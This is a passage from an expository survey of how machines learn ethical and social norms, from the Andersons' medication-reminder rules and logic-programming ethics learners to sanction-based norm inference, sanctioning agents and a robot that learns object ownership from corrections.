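In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson apply the method to a robot whose patient won't take his medicine. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave the matter alone. Under the learned rule, an action is preferable if it does better than the alternative by at least 1 on preventing harm or by at least 3 on benefit. It is also preferable if it is worse by no more than 1 on preventing harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

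Suppose the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Notifying the nurse scores +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and leaving the patient alone scores the reverse. Notifying is ahead by 2 on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, which meets none of the clauses. Leaving him alone meets the third clause, so the robot does that. If missing the dose would cause harm, notifying is ahead by 2 on avoiding harm, so the robot tells the nurse.

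Anderson and Anderson imagine how EthEl would spend a morning. A resident busy talking asks to take his medicine later, and the robot accepts. Before the second reminder, a doctor warns that the resident will soon be in pain without the medicine. This time the resident ignores the robot. It explains the problem, gets no answer and finds a nurse. Anderson and Anderson installed a principle of this type in a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe simulated and physical versions in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

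A robot that can remind, wait, notify or recharge ranks these actions by comparing them in pairs. *GenEth* describes the resulting preference as transitive, but the learning procedure does not guarantee this. For example, three actions might score +2, 0 and −2 on benefit and be otherwise equal. Under the reminder rule, the first two tie, as do the last two, because each action in the pair meets the third clause against the other. Yet the first is strictly better than the last, because it is ahead by 4. A designer would have to check for such cases separately.

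The two rules also treat a considered refusal differently. MedEthEx would accept the religious patient's decision, whereas the reminder robot would notify the nurse about any refusal that leads to harm. The robot's autonomy score runs only from −1 to +1 and cannot mark a refusal as fully autonomous. Both responses may be right, since telling a nurse is milder than pressing the patient, but the reminder rule does not distinguish a principled refusal from a distracted one.

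### When two verdicts clash

GenEth starts with no list of duties. The ethicist enters cases and names the features that matter in each. If two cases have identical scores and opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to distinguish them by adding a feature or widening the scale of an existing one.

One example dilemma is whether a car should take control from its driver. The ethicist decides that it should not if the driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, but should if the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason. The two cases could look alike if they were scored only on speed and respect for the driver. Adding a score for preventing imminent harm to people separates them.

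GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from six driving cases. Under one clause, the preferable action is the one that does better at staying in the lane, whatever else is at stake. Under another, it is the one that does better at preventing a collision. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child and the car could steer him back. Taking control is preferable under the first clause and leaving him alone is preferable under the second, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Because the rule is written out, a reader can find this conflict without a road test. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything such a system would face.

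The researchers evaluated their rules by putting 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving to five ethicists. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; without those answers, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, where agreement shows only that other ethicists share the trainer's verdicts. The remaining 11 or so test whether the rules generalize. Treatment refusals, MedEthEx's original subject, caused the most disagreement.

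### Background facts and exceptions

The Andersons use a narrow form of inductive logic programming (ILP) in which every condition is a minimum score. In general, an ILP learner receives positive examples, negative examples and background facts, and looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A designer limits which conclusions and conditions the rules may contain. Limits that are too tight may exclude the right rule, but loosening them too far makes the search take much longer.

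Suppose the background facts are that a, b and c are birds and c is a penguin, and the examples are that a and b fly and c does not. The learner can infer that X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin. Many logic programs treat "not a penguin" as true when they can't prove that X is a penguin, so a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that non-monotonic reasoning suits ethical rules, which hold by default and allow exceptions.

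The same three researchers had earlier tried the idea on a customer-service chatbot. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), a trainer enters possible answers to customers, along with facts about each answer and a verdict on it. The first example is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, which the trainer marks as unethical. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical. When the trainer enters an acceptable answer backed by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence.

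The next example is the claim that customers will get fat without the product, which plays on emotions and spreads a false belief. Either feature could explain the verdict until the trainer accepts an answer that plays on emotions without spreading a false belief. The program then adds a clause against false beliefs only. Dyoub and colleagues wanted the chatbot to learn that it is wrong to manipulate customers by frightening them, but their features don't distinguish manipulation from a fair appeal to emotion. A chatbot with these rules could scare people with true statements. The experiment was small, and the paper gives no accuracy figures.

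Dyoub and colleagues also contrast ILP with statistical learning, which finds correlations, and suggest that a logical rule's conditions cause its conclusion. This claim is too strong, because an induced rule is also a pattern in the examples. Only the fourth answer showed that false belief, not emotion, explained the trainer's third verdict.

### Repairing norms that already exist

A designer who has already written a set of norms may only need to correct it. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) used ILP to revise the rules of a simulated file-sharing community. After each download, members must share something before they may download again, but VIPs are exempt. In these rules, sharing creates permission to download and downloading ends it. Rules that change permissions over time in this way could also express the care robot's consent norm.

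The designer describes a sequence of events and marks which ones should count as violations. In the test sequence, Alice breaks the rules by downloading twice in a row, but Charlie may do the same because he is a VIP. If the existing rules give different results from the designer's, the program looks for the smallest revision that makes them match, counting each deleted rule and each added or removed condition as one step.

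The first revision correctly added an exception for VIPs. It also deleted a condition that contained a typing error, and the new rules produced unwanted violations at every step. These rules still met the designer's specification, which ruled out only particular violations. Once the designer specified that Alice's violation was the only one that should occur, the program corrected the typing error and added a missing rule about misuse. The final revision took 23 seconds.

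Corapi and colleagues prove that their method finds the intended rules if the designer supplies a complete set of cases and the rule language can express those rules. In practice, designers supply only some cases, so a wrong rule can go unnoticed in the rest.

### Verdicts instead of conduct

The learners in most of the earlier cases watched what people did and had to work out how much of it came from norms and how much from self-interest. Learning from people's verdicts largely avoids this problem. Suppose ten doctors agree that one should try again with the cancer patient, but six of them are short of time and accept his refusal in practice. A learner that watched them would conclude that doctors usually accept such refusals, while a learner that asked them would get ten verdicts in favor of trying again.

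Self-interest can still affect the rules through the choice of judge. Dyoub and colleagues want a company's code of conduct to guide its chatbot, and a company may profit from lenient verdicts on its own advertising.

Like the expert's labels on the air-combat runs, the ethicists' verdicts don't show what members of a group expect of one another. Hospital staff might generally accept a patient's refusal and resent a colleague who kept pressing. To learn that norm, the program would need verdicts from the staff and evidence that they expect others to agree.

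In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to relying on ethicists at all. They cite findings that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions and argue that ethicists do no better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior. Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons, for example by asking whether stealing a watch would still work if everyone with the same reasons did it.

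Hooker and Kim also object to Anderson and Anderson's view that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They argue that a machine may have no way to abstain. If a patient refuses his medicine and the robot does nothing, it has in effect chosen not to tell the nurse.

Hooker and Kim also criticize how the Andersons score autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 shareholders by a score of 1 each. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to rule this out, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This is a serious problem for a system that adds up scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them, and under its first clause a large enough difference on autonomy decides the case whatever the benefit. The objection does show how much depends on the scores,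 which a person has to assign before any learning starts.

### Compared with learning a reward

The Andersons chose clauses because they thought weights on the duties could not reproduce the verdicts. Let a, b and c be positive weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3c > 4(a + b), and the cancer case requires a + b > c. No positive weights satisfy both, so a reward learner that adds up weighted duties could not fit even these four cases.

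However, the conclusion depends on how the cases are coded. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. Enough harm could then outweigh autonomy, just as enough reward could outweigh the penalty that a learner inferred for walking on the grass. If the harm scale extended far enough, the weighted sum would favor pressing the religious patient, while the clause would still protect his refusal.

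Clauses are easier to read than a table of rewards, and GenEth can trace each one to the cases that led to it. Learning them also takes few examples, although the designer has already reduced each situation to a few numbers. The taxi model learned from far more data, but nobody had to judge any of the routes.

ILP of this kind handles mistaken verdicts badly. An ethicist who errs on average once in 20 verdicts has a 64% chance of making at least one error in a set of 20. The noisy-choice model in inverse reinforcement learning allows for occasional errors, but GenEth treats a contradiction as a sign of a missing feature. Some errors don't even cause a contradiction. If the ethicist had mistakenly judged that the doctor should press the patient with the virus, two clauses would have covered all four cases. Under that rule, the doctor would accept fully autonomous refusals and otherwise press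 for any benefit. The rule is shorter than the correct one, which would make the mistake harder to suspect.

Scale is also a problem. Three duties with nine possible differences each give 729 combinations, and Ross's seven duties would give about 4.8 million. Corapi and colleagues report that their search takes longer as the number of rules, time steps, errors and permitted conditions grows.

Later designs have combined learning with explicit principles in other ways. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a clinical advisor built on the same biomedical principles as MedEthEx. The advisor uses fuzzy cognitive maps (networks of factors joined by causal links) instead of induced clauses.

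A language model could help code the cases by turning a nurse's account of a refusal into duty scores, much as one drafted temporal formulas for the tool Janaka. ILP could then induce a rule that people can read and correct. But the language model would have to classify each refusal as fully autonomous or not, and under the Andersons' rule that classification alone can settle the case.

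## A restaurant where some customers are rebuked: reading norms from sanctions

The ethicists who trained MedEthEx and GenEth gave a verdict on every case, but members of most groups say nothing until someone breaks a rule, and then they may only shout. An onlooker learns that somebody disapproved but has to work out of what.

In 2010, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and two colleagues at the University of Otago studied this problem in a simulated restaurant. Customers arrive, order, eat, pay and leave. Some also tip, and the waiters sometimes shout at those who don't. Nobody tells the agents that there is a tipping norm. An obligation like this is harder to find than a prohibition because the waiter reacts to something the customer didn't do, which a record of events doesn't show.

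### Finding the missing tip

The agents use association rule mining, a technique for finding events that tend to occur together, such as buying diapers and buying beer. Each agent takes these steps:

1. It records what the people near it do, and remembers the last 5 to 50 events, depending on the experiment.
2. It treats certain events, such as a shout, as sanctions.
3. It sorts its records of customers and waiters into episodes that contain a sanction and episodes that do not. It looks only at the last few events before each sanction, and the number of these events is the window size.
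4. It finds the sequences of actions that precede sanctions at least as often as a first threshold requires.
5. It searches the episodes without sanctions for longer versions of those sequences, and keeps the ones that reach a second threshold. The extra action in the longer version may be the one that the sanctioned customers left out.
6. It asks a nearby agent whether the candidate is a norm, and moves on to the next candidate if the answer is no.

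In the restaurant example, every customer who got shouted at had paid and then left. Two of the six episodes without a sanction also included paying and leaving, but in both the customer tipped in between. "Pay, tip, leave" and "eat, pay, tip, leave" are therefore both candidate norms, and they fit the record equally well, so the agent has to ask.

The main simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and 4 waiters. With a window of one event, tipping was the agent's only candidate in 5% of 20 attempts, one of several in 65%, and absent in 30%. It was the only candidate in 55% of attempts with a window of three events and in 85% with a window of five, which covers everything a customer does before a sanction. An agent that set both thresholds at 100% generated 9 candidates, and one that set both at 50% generated 57.

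Lenient waiters make the norm harder to find, because when they don't shout at a non-tipper, that visit counts as an episode without sanctions. One experiment set the second threshold at 80%. If all customers visit equally often, tipping makes up at least 80% of the unsanctioned departures only when the waiters shout at about 70% or more of non-tippers. At a threshold of 50%, tipping would pass even if they hardly ever shouted, since 25 of the 46 customers tip.

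After the waiters stopped shouting at step 300, agents began to forget the norm around step 400, and all had forgotten it by step 500, although more than half of the customers were still tipping. The waiters started shouting again at step 600, and by step 850 every agent had relearned the norm.

A waiter's shout is also ambiguous because the waiter wants the money. A beggar might shout at people who give him nothing, even if no norm required them to give. Savarimuthu and his colleagues suggest letting customers who tip sanction those who don't, which they expect would spread the norm faster. These sanctions would also be better evidence of a norm, since another customer gains nothing from the tip.

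### Littering in a park

The group's companion study, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), is set in a park where some agents litter and others yell or shake their heads. The learner needs only the action sequences that often precede a sanction, because the offense is now in the record. If an agent eats, litters, walks on and gets yelled at, any of the three actions could be the offense, and more episodes narrow the candidates. The method also has to consider longer histories, as in the study's example of an auction house that forbids people who have won three items of one type in a row from bidding for a fourth.

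In the restaurant, the same search would propose bans on paying and leaving, because every customer who was shouted at had done both. The Otago group suggests that an agent looking for both kinds of norm should look for obligations first.

If an agent asks for a list of the local norms instead of observing behavior, the list might be long and mostly irrelevant, and the person answering might lie, according to the study. An agent that has already watched for a while can ask a narrower question, such as whether littering is forbidden. A liar can still mislead it, but only about a rule that fits what it has seen.

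### Reading avoidance instead of anger

Sanctions are rare where people mostly follow the norms. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi 2020, first presented in 2013) instead infers norms from agents who obey them. The observer knows the ways of reaching each goal that are open to everyone. It watches an agent, works out the agent's goal, and lists the other ways the agent could have reached it. Places or actions that appear in those alternatives but that the agent avoided may be prohibited. Anything the agent did is definitely allowed, and anything agents do every time they pursue a goal may be obligatory.

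Suppose travelers from Aberdeen to Paris can change in London or Amsterdam, and all of them change in Amsterdam. The observer will list a ban on London and a duty to pass through Amsterdam. A single traveler who goes through London permanently removes both norms from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts the cases for and against each norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of cases for to cases against exceeds a threshold.

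This resembles the search for forbidden routes in a grid world, but it doesn't account for how tempting the avoided route was. If agents avoid London only because it is more expensive, the method still records a ban. Oren and Meneguzzi list this among the sources of false norms, along with too few observations and steps for which there is no alternative. They also note that if a ban closes the only two ways into a place, the place itself looks forbidden, though they think this is harmless because obedient agents can't get there. Their only test, which was unpublished, used a simulated road network in which every driver obeyed, and they left a detailed evaluation to future work.

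### One update with all the evidence

In 2016 the two groups collaborated on *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues), which infers norms from compliance, violations and sanctions together. Agents travel through a network of places, and each candidate norm requires or forbids visiting a place. Some norms apply only after an agent has visited another place. For each candidate, the learner tracks the odds that it holds, compared with there being no norms at all, starting at 0.5.

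Each trip changes the odds twice. The learner first considers the route. It assumes that a traveler either respects the norm and picks at random among the routes that comply, or ignores it and picks among all routes. It then considers any rebukes along the way. In the experiments, other agents notice a violation with probability 0.99 and, having noticed it, sanction it with probability 0.99. There is also a probability of 0.01 at each step that someone punishes the traveler for private reasons. The probability of a rebuke right after a violation is therefore

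0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

and the probability of a rebuke when there was no violation is 0.01.

Suppose three equally good routes lead from a station to a museum, one over a bridge and one through the market, and the candidate norm forbids entering the market. Without the norm, a traveler takes each route with probability 1/3. Now suppose the norm exists, 99% of travelers respect norms, and the rest choose a route at random. A traveler then takes the bridge route with probability 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.498, so seeing someone take it multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.5. A traveler goes through the market with probability 0.01 × 1/3, so seeing that multiplies the odds by 0.01. If a traveler in the market is rebuked with probability 0.98 when the norm exists and 0.01 when it doesn't, seeing a rebuke there multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.01, or 98.

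| What the observer sees | Change in odds if 99% respect norms | Change in odds if 70% respect norms |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge route, no rebuke | × 1.5 | × 1.35 |
| Market route, rebuke | × 0.98 | × 29 |
| Market route, no rebuke | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 |

After one trip over the bridge and one rebuked trip through the market, the odds are only 0.73 if almost everyone obeys, because a violation is then so surprising that the rebuke only just makes up for it. The odds are about 20 if violations are common, and nearly all of that evidence comes from the rebuke. The people who read about litter in the street also became surer of the norm after a rebuke.

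Cranefield and colleagues compared this learner with the mining method and with plan recognition on a network of 35 places with seven real norms. Precision is the share of trips planned with a learner's inferred norms that complied with the real ones. Recall is the share of compliant behavior that its inferred norms permitted. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, after 20 observed trips with sanctions.

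| Probability that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian: precision, recall | Mining: precision, recall | Plan recognition: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The competing methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly everything that was allowed. The Bayesian learner did far better, though at least a third of its trips still broke a norm.

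The test favored the Bayesian method in several ways. The simulated travelers chose their routes by the same model that the learner used to interpret them. The norms came from the learner's own list of norm types, and Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods may express norms differently. The network was also a tree, according to a later paper from Otago. A tree has only one direct route between any two places, so a method that looks for avoided alternatives finds none, which may partly explain the zeros for plan recognition. For the same reason, a compliant trip on a tree can't raise the odds of a norm in the Bayesian method the way the bridge trip did in the example.

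### Norms from a grammar

The Bayesian learner needed a complete list of candidate norms, 1,932 in that network. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms of any length from smaller parts. Each rule has a probability, and these probabilities determine the prior. The prior assigns a probability of one half to there being no norm, and gives higher probability to short, general norms than to long, specific ones.

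The program searches with Markov chain Monte Carlo, like the table-setting learner. At each step it picks a part of the current norm at random, replaces it with a newly generated part, and keeps the result with a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the new norm fits the observations. Cranefield and Dhiman also lowered the weight of norms that explain the observations no better than assuming there is no norm.

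They tested it on a simulated robot arm that moves blocks into three zones. The hidden norm was that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot must put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks may also go in zone 3. If there is no norm, each zone has probability 1/3. If the robot respects the norm and has just put a red block in zone 1, a triangular block can only go in zone 2, so seeing it go there is three times as likely as it would be with no norm. A square block can go in zone 2 or 3, so seeing it go to either one is 1.5 times as likely.

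When up to a quarter of the runs ignored the norm, the true norm or an equivalent one had the highest posterior probability. Above that rate, the hypothesis that there was no norm sometimes explained the behavior better. Precision was 0.92 and recall 0.97 when every run respected the norm, and 0.82 and 0.94 when 55% of runs ignored it. The test covered one norm, with three trials at each rate. On the older travel task, the new method had slightly better precision than the 2016 one but worse recall when 1% of trips ignored the norms. It was somewhat worse on both measures when 30% did.

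The search also had not converged. A standard statistic that should fall toward 1 as the runs get longer rose from 1.05 to 1.24, so the sampled frequencies may not match the posterior. Cranefield and Dhiman suggest that the search still works if the goal is only to find the most probable norm.

Whether two norms are equivalent depends on the blocks in the test. If the only green block is square, a ban on green squares in zone 1 and a ban on all green blocks there count as the same norm. Adding a green triangle would make them different norms.

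### Learning what the group would punish

All these learners produce a written rule, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) do not. They learn by reinforcement in games where they can zap one another with a beam. An agent zapped twice in quick succession loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps. When another agent is in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it counts as approval. Every agent sees all of these events.

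Each agent trains a neural network to predict, from what a potential zapper sees, whether the group would disapprove. The designers give an agent a bonus for zapping when its network puts the probability of disapproval at one half or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the probability is lower. Agents have a reason to comply because being zapped harms them.

In one game, agents can replant berry bushes in red, green or blue, and berries grow faster when one color dominates. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green ones. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's color shows what it last planted and turns gray when it has been eating, so the others can spot a free-rider. Over 20 runs, agents with the prediction network settled on a dominant color more often than agents without it and earned more in total. Both groups zapped about equally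 often, so the gain came from better-aimed punishment. A second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar results.

Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. The agents amplify whatever pattern of punishment arises by chance early on, much as the three learners in the orchard convinced themselves to stand still when facing east. Here, however, the rule is more than a regularity and closer to a norm, because agents who deviate get zapped and each agent can predict it. The approval and disapproval still depend on a motive that the designers supplied.

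Because the cutoff is one half, these agents miss norms that are enforced less than half the time. In the lawn example, a single scolding was strong evidence of a norm, even though bystanders scolded only one in five people who crossed. The network would learn to predict a scolding with probability 0.2, so the agent would classify crossing the lawn as approved and lose reward for objecting to it.

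### Rules that serve no purpose

Real groups also enforce rules that have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules", as opposed to important rules, and argue that they help people judge how well a group enforces its norms in general.

Suppose a newcomer doesn't know whether she has joined a strict group, which punishes 80% of violations, or a lax one, which punishes 20%. Each punished violation she sees makes the strict group four times as likely relative to the lax one. If the only rule is against theft and thefts happen once a year, she will need years to learn which group she joined. If there is also a rule about hats that somebody breaks every week, three punished violations can move her from even odds to 64 to 1 within a month. This works only if the group enforces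 both rules equally strictly, and it may be more lenient about theft than about hats.

In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that silly rules made a group's system of norms more robust to shocks to its members' confidence in it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that when the silly rules burdened agents little enough, groups kept up their population better after such shocks. It then tested the idea on agents that learn by reinforcement and found that silly rules helped them learn stable enforcement. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, a 2022 follow-up by Köster and others gave agents a ready-made classification of what is forbidden, which could help them learn to enforce and comply.

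Silly rules are also a good test of learning from sanctions, because a learner can't guess the rule about hats from what it knows about people, the way it could guess a ban on theft. For this reason, *Reading the Room* tested language models on 48 arbitrary norms.

### When a rebuke misleads

The Bayesian learner allows for private punishment, but treats it as random noise that can strike any traveler at any step, whereas real spite is aimed at particular people. Suppose a market trader has quarreled with a neighbor and shouts at her each time she passes his stall. Where 70% of people respect norms, each shout multiplies the odds of a ban on the market by 29, so three shouts multiply them by about 25,000. The learner counts the shouts as independent evidence, though they all come from one quarrel. Watching whether he shouts at other people, and whether other traders shout at her, would expose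 the mistake. Cranefield and colleagues propose a similar remedy for future work, giving less weight to agents who often rebuke trustworthy ones.

Counting sanctioners fails against bullying, where many people join in. If a whole class jeers at one boy, the learner will find plenty of sanctioners, and mining will turn up whatever he usually does beforehand as the violation. A better clue is whether he could have avoided the jeering by acting differently. If he is jeered at whatever he does, and others are not jeered at for the same conduct, the sanctions target him, and there may be no rule about the conduct. There may still be a norm that members of the class must join in, and a classmate jeered at for refusing would be evidence of it.

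Norms that nobody breaks cause the opposite problem, because the agents in the restaurant delete a norm when sanctions stop. According to the park study, sanctions may stop because everyone has accepted the norm. An agent that then deletes it will break it, get punished and learn it again, which is tolerable for litter but not for norms against violence. A related problem arose with the zapping agents, whose group reward rose early and then fell when their networks kept learning throughout training. One explanation Vinitsky and colleagues offer is that once a behavior disappears, the network gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group punished it. They stopped training the networks after a fixed time, which preserves old norms but prevents agents from learning new ones.

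All of this assumes that the learner can recognize a sanction. The park study assumes a module that identifies yelling and head-shaking as disapproval, and acknowledges that building one is difficult. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all players know which acts are sanctions, but note that people can't always tell whether a car horn is one, since drivers also honk to warn of danger. Zapping is ambiguous in their games, because agents also zap rivals to get at the berries. An early rule such as "zap anyone who might take the berry you can see" could therefore be mistaken for a norm.

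A sanction combines a penalty with a message about the norm. *Punish and Voice* separates the two in a public-good game, in which each player gains by keeping money that would do more good in a common pot. Some groups could punish, some could send messages, and some could do both. Punishment improved cooperation when it came with a signal about the norm. A learner that sees only the penalty misses the message that explains it.

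*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* also describes "metanorms", informal rules about how to respond to violations, which vary substantially between societies. A newcomer used to shouting may not notice the rebuke when a host stops refilling his glass. Delayed sanctions are harder still to learn from. Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction comes immediately after the violation, but if the host leaves the newcomer off the next guest list, a learner that looks back over only the last five events will miss the violation.

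## A robot that learns who owns what: corrections and spoken instruction

The agents in the restaurant had to infer which action had got a stranger shouted at, but a robot interrupted mid-action has at least a record of what it was doing when the person objected. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) used such interruptions to teach property norms to Baxter, a two-armed robot. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker is telling the robot not to pick up the mug because it belongs to Casey.

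### Rules, permissions and owners

The robot keeps a separate record for each of these:

- Norms are logical rules that forbid an action under certain conditions. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" bans throwing away anything that belongs to somebody. The robot treats whatever no rule forbids as allowed.
- Permissions allow or forbid an action on one particular object. They are the examples from which the robot induces norms, and they also record exceptions, as when Blake lets the robot handle everything except a favorite pencil.
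- Ownership is a list of probabilities, one for each person and object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people share things.

When the robot is unsure who owns an object, it is also unsure which norms apply to that object. Suppose it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with probability 0.75, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability exceeds a threshold its user has set.

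### Revising rules one correction at a time

The robot uses a form of inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx did, but its examples arrive one by one while it works. When someone forbids an action that no rule covers, the program starts from the most general rule, as GenEth does. This rule bans the action for every object, and the program adds conditions to exempt objects for which the action is known to be allowed. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the program searches for a description that fits the allowed object and as few forbidden ones as possible, then exempts the objects that fit it from the rule.

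Suppose the robot first learns that it may not pick up Xuan's cup. It has no record of any object it may pick up, so nothing contradicts even a ban on picking up anything. Someone then lets it pick up a block that nobody owns. The robot can exempt unowned objects, which leaves a ban on picking up owned ones. If the block had been Blake's, the robot could have exempted Blake's things, blocks, or any other category that includes the block but not the cup, and one example would not have been enough to choose between them.

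People can also state a rule. Tan and colleagues assume that speakers leave out details that the context supplies, but don't use narrow words when they mean something broad. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means everybody's stuff. The program therefore adds conditions to a stated rule if the rule would otherwise forbid something already known to be allowed, but it doesn't widen the rule.

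### Working back from a ban to an owner

A robot that already knows a rule can use a correction to infer who owns something. If the rule forbids throwing away owned things and someone stops the robot from throwing away a can, the can probably belongs to somebody. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible owner.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Casey owns the can, and nobody else could own it. If ownership is the only ground for a ban, the robot expects a ban with probability 0.3, and a ban raises the probability that Casey owns the can to 1. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things and thinks the can is red with probability 0.5, it expects a ban with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and a ban raises the probability that Casey owns the can to only 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

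The answer of 1 is too confident, because the calculation assumes that the robot's rules contain every possible reason for an objection. The person may have objected because the can was full of paint. The robot decides what to revise by checking what share of its instructions conflict with its current rules. If more than 10% do, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and updates its beliefs about owners. With 20 instructions on record, it would look for new rules only after a third conflict. It would therefore treat the first sign of a ban on throwing away paint as evidence about who owns the paint.

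The starting probabilities come from a statistical classifier that uses an object's position, its color and the last time each person handled it. The conclusions from Bayes' rule don't go back into the classifier, because the robot would then be counting its own guesses as evidence.

### Twenty blocks and three owners

In simulation, three people each owned five colored blocks, and five blocks had no owner. Blocks with the same owner lay close together. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up anything belonging to person 2, and not to collect anything red. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over 100 trials.

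| Share of blocks with instructions | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| 25% | 0.787 | 0.761 |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with 0.583, the score of a robot that treats every action as allowed. A harder comparison is a robot that always gives the more common verdict for each action. Three quarters of the blocks belong to someone, a quarter belong to person 2, and about a quarter are red, so this robot would score about 0.75. With instructions on a quarter of the blocks, the learned rules did hardly better than that. With instructions on at least half of the blocks, and with the owners known, the learned rules were generally equivalent to the true ones.

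In a second test, the robot learned the owners and permissions for half of the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest with about 0.90 accuracy. Inferring owners from rules made no real difference (0.897 with it, 0.904 without), which is unsurprising because the robot heard who owned each block along with the instruction.

The robot then had to collect all the blocks in one task and throw them all away in another, and the teacher corrected it after each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes on each task, while a robot that learned nothing averaged 8.75 and 15 respectively. On the collecting task, its rules reached an accuracy of 0.975, but its beliefs about who owned each block reached only 0.344. Only person 2's property mattered in that task, so the teacher never mentioned the other owners.

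The physical robot, a Baxter, appears in video demonstrations without measurements. Asked to clear a table, it tries to discard a red object, and a person says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then leaves that object and the other red ones alone, having correctly predicted that they all belong to the same person. A second person orders it to throw one of them away, and it refuses. When he claims to be the object's only owner, it obeys.

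The last step is a weakness, because a person who wants something thrown away has a reason to lie about owning it, and the robot has no way to discount his claim. The robot also learns norms only for its own actions, so it can learn that it may not touch Xuan's cup but not whether Jake may. It cannot learn rules that involve time, such as the duty to return borrowed items, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

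### A push on the arm

People can also correct a robot physically. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug too high above a table and someone pushes its arm down. Many robots yield to the push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about the person's reward. It assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table, and that the robot knows the features but not the weights.

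The program smoothly bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result to be the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights θ and plans a new path:

new θ = old θ + η (Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and η sets the step size. Suppose height adds up to 30 along the planned path and 24 along the wanted one. With η = 0.05, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the task.

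A push often changes more than the person intended. If this push also tilts the mug, so that total tilt rises from 2 to 6, the weight on tilt goes up by 0.2 and the robot begins to favor tilting. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight on the feature the person was most likely trying to correct, which here is height. Someone who wants to fix two things may then have to push twice.

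Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people, who had to get a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. The participants pushed with less total force and for less time when the robot learned from them. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well it understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they found it no more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9). The conditions were easy because all ten had technical backgrounds, the researchers showed them the desired path beforehand, and the robot's reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting.

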